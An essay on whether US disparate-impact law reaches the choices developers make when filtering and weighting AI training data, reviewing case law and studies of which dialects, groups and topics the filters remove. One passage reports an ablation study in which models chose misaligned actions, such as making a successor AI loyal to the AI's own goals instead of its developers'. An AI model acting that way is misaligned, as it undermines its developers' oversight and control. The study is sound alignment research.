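# Legal accountability for value choices in curating AI training data

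## Training data, protected groups and the disparate-impact test

To curate training data, a developer (an organisation that trains an AI model or builds a product on one) chooses, filters, weights and writes the data that the model learns from. Some of these decisions rest on judgments about which writing is good or which behaviour is acceptable. Those judgments can change how the model treats people when an employer uses it to rank job applicants or a lender uses it to assess borrowers. The United States doctrine of disparate impact might apply to these decisions. Under this doctrine, a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms people who share a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, even if nobody intended it to.

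Courts developed the disparate-impact test in disputes over aptitude tests, diploma requirements and promotions. It is much less clear whether the test also applies to decisions about which web pages to delete from a dataset.

### How developers choose data

A language model learns statistical patterns from text and uses them to produce or score new text. It generally does well on text similar to what it saw often in training. So a developer who includes more of one kind of text and less of another is deciding, roughly, what the model will be good at.

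*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each piece of text a number, such as 1 if the text has more than ten tokens (words or word fragments) and 0 otherwise, or the estimated probability that the text is a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then converts that number into a count of how often the text will appear in the final dataset. A count of 0 removes the text, 1 includes it once, and anything higher repeats it. Filtering allows only counts of 0 or 1, while weighting, which the survey calls mixing, allows any whole number. When weighting, developers commonly give the same utility to a whole source, such as all books or all web text.

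The developer picks these functions to maximise some objective, such as the model's score on a set of tests. Once someone has set the objective, choosing data is mostly an engineering problem. Setting the objective involves value choices, and someone has to set one at each stage.

Curating training data starts with collection. Much of the text for pretraining, the first and largest training stage, comes from Common Crawl, an archive that in late 2023 held around 250 billion web pages and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. A developer who starts there accepts text published openly on the web as a stand-in for human writing in general. Suppose the developer adds court opinions and company reports but leaves out transcripts of local radio. People who mostly talk, or who write only in private groups, then contribute less to what the model learns. The developer may never have thought about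 these people, but has in effect judged that it can do without them.

Next, the developer filters out junk web pages, usually aiming to keep only "high-quality" text. Albalak and colleagues point out that this target is ambiguous, unlike "text in French". A developer can define it by scoring pages on their similarity to Wikipedia and dropping those below a cut-off, such as 0.9. This could easily exclude careful advice on looking after a parent with dementia because it is written in a chatty dialect. The developer has made encyclopedia prose the standard of good writing, and a higher cut-off enforces that standard more strictly.

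Weighting raises a similar issue, but its effects are harder to see because no text has to be removed. A developer who repeats published books three times and uses web text once has tripled the influence of authors whom publishers accepted. There may be good reasons for this, such as that books have usually been edited, but the choice still reflects a view about whose writing deserves more attention.

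Post-training is the later training, on smaller curated datasets and feedback, that shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. Developers often commission this data, asking people to write sample answers or pick the better of two. If the developers' instructions ask for a "professional" cover letter, someone has to decide what professional means, including whether a letter that mentions five years at home with children qualifies.

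Some curation steps involve little judgment. Stripping formatting code out of a web page is nearly neutral, and deleting duplicates mostly saves computation. But the objectives of curation compete. Albalak and colleagues list five common ones: model performance, efficient use of data, efficient selection, honest evaluation, and less bias and toxicity. They note that a developer may care more about efficiency than toxicity at the pretraining stage, which may be defensible but is still a value judgment.

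They also report that only a few organisations know how to select data effectively, and many of them do not share their methods. This makes a lawsuit difficult from the start, because a person who suspects that a data choice harmed them will usually not know what the choice was.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, covers two kinds of discrimination, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact occurs when an employer's practices are not intended to discriminate but have a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group.

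A police force that refuses to let women be officers is engaging in disparate treatment. Fourteen state attorneys general use this example in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued in September 2026. If the force instead requires every officer to be at least five feet ten inches tall, it applies the same rule to everybody and may have no view about women, but the rule has a disparate impact because it excludes far more women than men. A woman who challenges the rule has to prove that effect, but not what the chief was thinking. The force then has to justify the height requirement.

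Like the complaint about the height rule, most complaints about training data concern discriminatory results rather than deliberate discrimination. Deleting Black applicants' résumés from a hiring dataset because of their race would be an easy case. In *When Machines Discriminate*, which defends the disparate-impact doctrine, Bains argues that most AI systems involve no such deliberate design, and that secrecy and complexity would hide it if they did. Bains expects disparate-impact liability to push developers to test for discriminatory results and adjust their training data. This prediction assumes that the law applies to developers and their data.

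### How courts and Congress built the doctrine

The disparate-impact doctrine begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned a power station in Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. Before Title VII, the company employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four departments that employed only whites. When the company ended that policy in 1965, it made a high school diploma a condition of transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work in any department except Labor. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. Neither test measured the ability to learn a particular job. White employees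 hired before the diploma rule continued to work satisfactorily and win promotions.

In Griggs v. Duke Power, the lower courts found no racial purpose behind the company's diploma and test requirements, and the Court of Appeals let them stand. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that good intent does not save procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" against a group, because Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as at motives. An employer could keep such a requirement only if it related to job performance, a defence the Court called business necessity. The diploma requirement resembles a quality filter for training data in that the company used it as a convenient stand-in for merit without checking it against how people actually did the work.

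In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court set out the order of proof. Workers first show that a test selects people in a racial pattern markedly different from that of the applicant pool. The employer must then prove that the test is job related. If it does, the workers may still show that another selection device would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect. According to *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022), courts in these early years held employers to a strict version of necessity, even when the practice was seniority.

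In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court held that disparate-impact analysis covers discretionary decisions as well as fixed rules such as test and diploma requirements. The bank had passed over a Black employee, Clara Watson, for promotion four times based on its supervisors' judgment. The holding matters for training data because a fair amount of curation is discretionary. Four of the justices added that the plaintiff must isolate and identify the specific practice responsible for the statistical gap.

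A majority adopted that condition a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). The workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly nonwhite, and the better jobs outside the cannery line went mostly to whites. An appeals court had accepted those figures as enough to start a case, but the Supreme Court did not. According to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Court worried that employers who faced liability for raw imbalances would protect themselves with racial quotas. Under the ruling, an employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that the justification failed.

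Congress reversed the second of these rulings in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. Employers again had to prove business necessity. Plaintiffs still had to identify a specific practice, with an exception that could matter a good deal for AI. If a plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

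The last case in the line, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), extended the doctrine from employment to housing. A Dallas non-profit complained that a state agency awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black city neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court decided by 5 to 4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, as Consumer Finance Monitor recounts in *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). The majority also required "robust causality", so that a defendant is not liable for disparities it did not create.

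### The three steps and who must prove them

Congress placed the test in 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k). A case that gets as far as trial goes through it in this order:

1. The complaining party, usually a worker or rejected applicant, must demonstrate that a particular practice of the employer's causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The usual evidence is a gap in selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get the favourable decision.
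2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer does so, the complaining party can still win by demonstrating that there is an alternative practice with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

At each step, a party must "demonstrate" something, which the U.S. Code defines as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. Production means putting forward enough evidence to raise the point. Persuasion means convincing the court, so the party that bears this burden loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The applicant therefore bears the risk of uncertainty at the first and third steps, and the employer bears it at the second. In a dispute over training data, the uncertainty will often be large, because the applicant has to prove causation with evidence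 that is mostly in a developer's files.

The meaning of "job related" and "business necessity" in the disparate-impact test remains unsettled because Congress never defined either term. The Office of Legal Counsel now reads them to require only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose. That reading is part of a wider federal campaign against the doctrine, and courts do not have to follow it.

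How effective the alternative practice must be is also open to argument. The Office of Legal Counsel describes it as "equally effective", but puts those words in brackets because they do not appear at that point in the statute. Congress instead told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court required equal effectiveness in *Wards Cove*. A plaintiff can argue that Congress meant to remove that requirement, but an employer can answer that four justices had already stated it in *Watson* the year before.

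### Other statutes

Title VII covers only employment, and its protected characteristics do not include age or disability. Other federal statutes cover those characteristics and areas outside employment, but some recognise disparate impact more firmly than others.

- The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but an employer can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees, and not job applicants, can bring these claims.
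- Disability law has the clearest wording. In the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 Congress expressly prohibited selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, people with disabilities, unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity.
- For housing, *Inclusive Communities* settles that claims are available. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development, HUD (2026), proposed to remove its own regulations on discriminatory effects and leave the matter to the courts. The law firm Nixon Peabody, in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), advised housing providers to go on checking their policies, since liability rests on precedent whatever the department does.
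- Credit is the most contested. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, and recognition came from Regulation B, the rule that implements it, which had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deleted that test with effect from 21 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley describes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, on the view that the Act does not permit such claims. Two civil rights and community groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 to restore it, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.
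- Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 governs programmes that receive federal money. Its text reaches only intentional discrimination, and disparate impact entered through agency regulations, which private individuals have been unable to enforce in court since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). The Justice Department rescinded its version in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

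The state attorneys general stress that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a statute, and that state civil rights laws also prohibit unjustified disparate impacts. That seems right, but the argument protects credit claims rather poorly, because they depended so heavily on a regulation. It protects employment claims well, because the statute itself contains the disparate-impact test.

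### Where a claim about training data could fail

Suppose an employer ranks résumés with a tool built on a language model. When choosing web pages to train the model, its developer kept only those that resembled Wikipedia. The tool recommends Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, and a Black applicant sues, blaming the filter. At which step of the disparate-impact test would the claim succeed or fail?

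A disparate-impact claim over training data might fail before the first step of the test. Title VII claims run against a "respondent", which the U.S. Code defines as an employer, an employment agency, a labour organisation, a training programme or a federal body. The employer fits that definition but did not choose the data, and the developer that chose it may never have hired or rejected anyone in the case.

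If the applicant gets past that, she has to identify a particular practice and show that it caused the gap. The employer's use of the tool is plainly a practice, but the filter is one choice among hundreds, made long before the employer bought the tool. The clearest proof would be an ablation, an experiment that compares models trained identically except for one element, but a rejected job applicant cannot realistically train two language models.

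At the second step, the employer has to show that the practice is job related for the position in question, but the developer designed the filter with no position in mind. A court could find that the filter fails the test for that reason, or it could look only at whether the finished tool picks good workers.

The third step looks more promising for the applicant, at least in theory. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a predictive model has a disparate impact, there is almost always another model that performs equally well and has less disparate impact. They attribute this to the many choices in building a model, each of which rules out some models the developer could have built. Whether the same is true of the choice of pretraining text is an empirical question. The test also requires that the respondent refuse the alternative, and here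 the respondent is an employer that cannot retrain the model.

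## Whose text the filters remove

The rejected applicant in the example above blamed a filter that kept only web pages resembling Wikipedia. Her claim depends on such a filter removing more text connected with Black people than with white people. Many filters do remove more text connected with some groups than with others, but which group is more affected depends on the filter, and the results for Wikipedia-based filters do not help her case.

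### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a blocklist: the developer supplies a list of forbidden words, and a program deletes every page that contains one. The best-documented example comes from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, on which Google trained its T5 models. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) traced how its builders made it from one snapshot of Common Crawl, which held 1.1 billion documents in English. Rules about length, punctuation and language reduced that to 395 million, and a blocklist then reduced it to 365 million. The list's original purpose was to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes the word "sex", so it can delete health advice as well as pornography.

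A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or acceptable, and picks up which words and phrases go with each label. It then gives each new sentence or page a probability of being toxic, and the developer removes everything above a cut-off such as 0.8. This is less crude than a blocklist, but the result depends on the labellers' opinions about what is offensive, and different classifiers flag different text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared the classifiers used for two public datasets, Dolma and the Pile, and found that the Pile's classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's did.

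Quality classifiers work in a similar way but aim at good writing. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is an influential example. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Collect examples of good text. They took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.
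2. Collect 240 million words from ordinary web pages for contrast.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each word or short phrase a weight. The weight is positive if the phrase points towards the good text and negative if it points towards the ordinary web.
4. Add up the weights for a new page to get a sum s, and convert it to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(-s)). A page with s = 0 scores 0.5, and a page with s = 2 scores about 0.88.
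5. Keep the pages that score above a cut-off, or keep each page with a chance that rises with its score.

The classifier learns only how Wikipedia, books and popular links differ from the rest of the web.

Some newer quality classifiers are trained on a language model's ratings instead. For the public dataset FineWeb-Edu, a large model graded pages for educational value and a smaller classifier learned to imitate the grades. Style still seems to affect scores strongly. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that pages rewritten in Wikipedia's style outscored the originals in all 26 subject areas. Human raters following the same grading instructions as the language model scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than it did, although these were pages on which the rewriting had made an unusually large difference.

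Developers usually apply several filters in a row, which together remove most of the text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a set of rules modelled on those for the RefinedWeb dataset left 13% of the raw text.

### Text by a group

A filter can affect a group by removing text that its members wrote, text that mentions them, or text that would make a model serve them better. These kinds of text overlap only partly. For example, a Black engineer's blog post about bridges isn't about Black people, and removing a racist rant about Black people may well be good for them.

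Most of the evidence on race and authorship concerns dialect, since web pages rarely state their author's race. Dodge and colleagues ran C4 through a dialect classifier that had learned from 60 million tweets and census data how word use varies among racial and ethnic groups. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents that the classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned.

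Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same classifier on 12 public corpora, including C4. They call the dialect African American Language. It is a variety of English with its own grammar, which many but not all African Americans speak, and in which "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. Their counts allow a simple calculation of what the C4 blocklist did:

- Documents classified as African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604. That is a loss of 166,428, or 37%.
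- The whole corpus fell from 395 million documents to 365 million. That is a loss of 30 million, or about 8%.

The blocklist removed these documents at almost five times the overall rate, leaving 63% of them compared with 92% of all documents. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact, does not apply to this comparison because it concerns people.

The same counts suggest that the blocklist is not the main reason C4 contains so little of the dialect. Documents classified as African American Language made up 0.11% of the corpus before the blocklist was applied and 0.08% after. Either the pages Common Crawl collects contain very little of the dialect, or the earlier cleaning had already removed most of it. Dodge and colleagues compared dialects only before and after the blocklist, so their figures don't show which explanation is right. Deas and colleagues suspect that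 the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of natural speech are not widely available online.

The classifier's labels are also unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language, all with training in linguistics, to read a sample of the C4 documents that the classifier had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of documents to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. The classifier was therefore least accurate where its probabilities were highest. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

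This makes the 37% hard to interpret. It reliably measures what happened to documents with a certain label, but more than half of those documents may not contain the dialect, so the loss of genuine African American Language could be larger or smaller. Some was probably lost, because a separate classifier that looks for 17 grammatical features of the dialect found all of them less often after the blocklist. The feature that declined most was the missing "is" in sentences like "he running". Deas and colleagues think this could mean that the blocklist affects some speakers, such as Southern or working-class ones, more than others.

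Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good writing, which is a difficulty for the applicant, who is complaining about this kind of filter.

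The 13-to-3 result also has a weakness. Deas and colleagues selected African American texts by taking those the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 this was the range where human readers found the dialect least often. Some of the filters may therefore have been penalising song lyrics and keyword lists. A second test, with texts from known sources, also suggests this. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations between speakers of the dialect than tweets or hip hop lyrics.

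Most filters are biased against African American Language, but the size of the bias depends on the filter and the kind of text. Nobody has measured the combined effect of a whole pipeline on text known to be in the dialect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the usual pipeline "effectively filters out minority dialects", which seems too strong for African American Language.

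A filter's scores can also vary with where a writer goes to school. Gururangan and colleagues applied their copy of the GPT-3 filter to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, and linked the schools to census and education data. In a regression on 968 of the schools, articles scored higher if the school was large, urban, and in an area with expensive homes and many graduates. Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised the average score by one percentage point, as did quadrupling the size of the school. A school in an entirely rural county would score about seven points below one in an entirely urban county, other things equal. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

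Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The scores did not match other ideas of quality very well. Articles from factually unreliable news outlets scored about the same as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored lower than fan fiction.

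Wealth and rural residence are not protected characteristics under Title VII, so these results matter to a discrimination claim only to the extent that those traits correlate with race or national origin. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied the people behind the text more directly. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, extracted what the owners wrote about their interests, jobs and locations, and ran another page from each site through ten filters. For most of the filters, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. A filter unaffected by anything connected with a person's role would remove about 10% of the pages in every role.

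Removal rates varied a good deal. A classifier modelled on GPT-3's removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 23% of those by estate agents. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations generally scored a little lower. Some roles are closely related to protected characteristics. A classifier trained on Wikipedia removed about 20% of pages whose owners called themselves "momma" or "mama". Yet "mummy", "christian" and "catholic" were among the roles kept most often by a filter meant only to detect English. Lucy and colleagues did not measure race or gender, because people seldom state them on such pages and guessing them risks error, so these results are hints at most.

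Results were clearer for location, with one language filter 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. This was partly because many of the Asian pages listed products, but when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic, Asian pages still scored lowest on every language filter. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and the filters tended to score them as not English enough.

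Two other findings suggest that filters don't always favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to do better than individuals because they have editors and budgets, but nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often, even within the same topic. They also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output. Topic often influenced filtering more than who the author was or where they lived. *Organize the Web* (2025) suggests that much of quality filtering amounts to weighting by topic and format. Copying only the mix of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter produces, without scoring individual pages for quality, kept up to 84% of the filter's benefit to model performance.

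### Text about a group

A filter may remove text about a group regardless of who wrote it. Dodge and colleagues clustered by content 100,000 documents that the C4 blocklist had removed. Only 31% were in largely sexual clusters, and others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Among the mentions of identities they checked, those of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. They then read 50 removed documents that mentioned lesbian or gay people. Of those mentioning "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 22% of those mentioning "lesbian". Some of these were about same-sex marriage.

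Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of Common Crawl, with about 103,000 documents in each, and found the mentions of people who have entries in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The researchers then tested seven filters. The table gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

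| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier (popular web links) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The blocklist and the toxicity classifier removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men, while the quality classifiers did the reverse. The quality classifiers also removed far more text altogether, so their effect could easily outweigh that of the other filters. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By these figures, the blocklist alone would lower that share to 21.2%, while the classifier based on popular web links would raise it to 24.7%. A developer who used both might end up with a dataset in which women make up a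 larger share of mentions than on the raw web.

Stranisci and Hardmeier put less weight on the quality results because the quality filters were poor at finding harmful text, so the filters' effect on men is not a by-product of removing harm. That is a fair point about safety, but it does not help much in judging who disappears from the data, since a model cannot learn from a sentence that was deleted for any reason. The larger limitation is that people with Wikidata entries are mostly public figures, and mentions of them may differ from mentions of everyone else.

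A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers groups as well as named individuals. It examined about 73,000 Common Crawl sentences that at least one of four common filters had flagged. The C4 blocklist had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones (5.7%), because it contains no terms aimed at transgender people.

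These percentages cover only sentences that had already set off at least one filter. The 76.8% figure therefore shows that when text about transgender people sets off a filter, the C4 blocklist is usually involved, not that the blocklist would remove 76.8% of all writing about transgender people. The same limit applies to the audit's most extreme figure, 99.3% of Central American mentions. A toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1% of those sentences, which suggests that they contained sexual vocabulary more often than abuse.

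### Text that benefits a group

Removing text by or about a group does not necessarily harm the group. Dodge and colleagues argue that it does, because a model will perform poorly on language it has rarely seen. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the blocklist. Whether removing the text changes decisions about people is a separate question. A count of missing documents can therefore only be the start of a disparate-impact claim.

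Some of the text the filters removed was probably no loss. Deas and colleagues asked their readers to judge the C4 documents in which they had recognised African American Language. Even after the blocklist was applied, the readers judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes and 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to produce. Both rates were higher before the blocklist. The readers also thought that 51% of the texts were unlikely to be by native speakers. Most of those did not seem to be written by humans, and others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect to sell things. A developer who simply added more text like this would raise the dialect's share of the data but teach the model a caricature of it.

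It is unclear who should decide which texts are beneficial. The three readers were all native speakers, yet their agreement about which texts were stereotypical was no better than chance. A group's members may also want different things from a model in different roles. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, though these users could still want to be understood when they write in their own dialect.

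The 2026 audit ran into similar difficulties. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to keep each one by weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. The rate for all flagged text may be lower, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students' reasons for keeping text were often practical. For example, Dolma's toxicity classifier had flagged a sentence they would have kept because it explained how doctors examine warts. They would have removed an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified sex workers, but kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

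Lucy and colleagues point out that people may object to a company training on their writing without consent or in breach of copyright. People who object benefit when a filter discards their pages.

### What developers disclose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public datasets and filters that researchers rebuilt, because developers of the leading commercial models have mostly not published their own data or filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others, did not mention how the developers filtered harmful text from pretraining data. Google's report on its Gemma models mentioned heuristics and classifiers for removing "harmful or low-quality content" but gave little further detail. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that disclosure had declined since C4, which is available both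 with and without blocklist filtering.

A few developers still publish details of their filtering. The builders of Dolma tested their toxicity classifier on different English dialects and reported the results. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, lists its quality filters and identifies where its developers did not apply their toxicity filter. They exempted FineWeb-Edu, for example, on the grounds that selecting for educational content had already filtered it. That assumption is open to question, since Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a quality classifier based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the toxic ones. The educational classifier may well do better, but outsiders can question the exemption only because the developers disclosed it.

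Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a filter word list also publish how often it flags text about different groups. This would take fairly little work, since the developer already has the list and the text. The figures would not reveal who wrote the text, but the applicant would at least learn whether the filter she blames removes text about Black people more often than text about white people.

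## How data choices change a model's decisions about people

Even if the applicant obtained those figures and they showed that the filter removed more text about Black people, she wouldn't know whether the removal affected her. A model trained with that text might judge applicants the same way as one trained without it.

Researchers have several ways to study how training data affects a model, and some reveal more about causes than others. The best is an ablation, in which researchers change only one part of the data, so any difference in behaviour larger than chance must come from that change. Comparing a model before and after post-training takes less work and shows the effect of the whole stage, but developers change many things during that stage, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. An audit takes even less work because it needs only the finished model. Auditors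 can discover that a model responds differently to a résumé when they change the name at the top, but they usually can't tell why.

Most ablations measure outcomes such as how a model would act as an AI assistant or which stereotypes it reproduces, rather than its decisions about people. The evidence on hiring comes mainly from before-and-after comparisons and audits.

### Ablations of training data

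In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The models' training data differed only in its text about AI. The first model learned from unfiltered data. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data, and replaced it with other documents from the same dataset. The other two learned from the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

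The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The synthetic documents dealt with situations like those in the article scenarios, but not those in the textbook scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against its developers' intentions.

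| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The differences persisted after all four models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the effects were not always easy to predict. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered model after post-training.

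This experiment measures a model's dispositions as an AI assistant, not its decisions about groups of people, but it shows that a small share of the pretraining text can greatly change what a model chooses. The synthetic documents were much more targeted than an ordinary filter, however. For each article scenario, Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose the aligned action. A developer who keeps only pages resembling Wikipedia isn't targeting any particular behaviour, so that filter might have a much smaller effect on a model's hiring decisions.

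Such effects do not always last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions. One likely reason for the contrast with Tice and colleagues is that their synthetic documents contained about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as the animal documents. Tice and colleagues also mixed their documents in throughout pretraining, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh added theirs afterwards.

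Other ablations come closer to measuring discrimination by testing for stereotypes. The usual tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. A score of 50% counts as unbiased, and a higher score means more stereotyping.

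Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used these tests to study the effects of removing toxic text. They trained small models on about 100 million words of text, in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences reduced stereotyping considerably and slightly harmed the models' language skills. To check whether this was just because the models had less data, they also tried removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences instead. This harmed language skills to the same extent but reduced stereotyping less.

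The toxicity classifier described in the previous section removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. Trhlik and colleagues' result suggests that such a filter could also leave the model with fewer stereotypes about women, so removing text about a group may not always harm that group.

It's less clear why dropping toxic sentences worked. Trhlik and colleagues also had a language model reword the toxic sentences inoffensively without changing their meaning, but this reduced stereotyping surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewording may have introduced the rewriting model's biases. Another possibility is that a politely worded stereotype is still a stereotype, in which case rude language is the wrong thing to filter for.

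They also tried balancing the data by gender, adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence that contained a gendered word. This enlarged the corpus by about 59%, and stereotyping clearly fell. As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences, which had only a small effect.

Results from larger models are less consistent. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 one-billion-parameter models whose developers had varied only the pretraining data, for example by removing individual sources or applying quality filters. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. One quality filter kept only the 10% of documents that a classifier ranked highest. Stereotyping on CrowS-Pairs rose by 3.70 percentage points when this filter was applied to one web corpus and fell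 by 1.85 points when it was applied to another.

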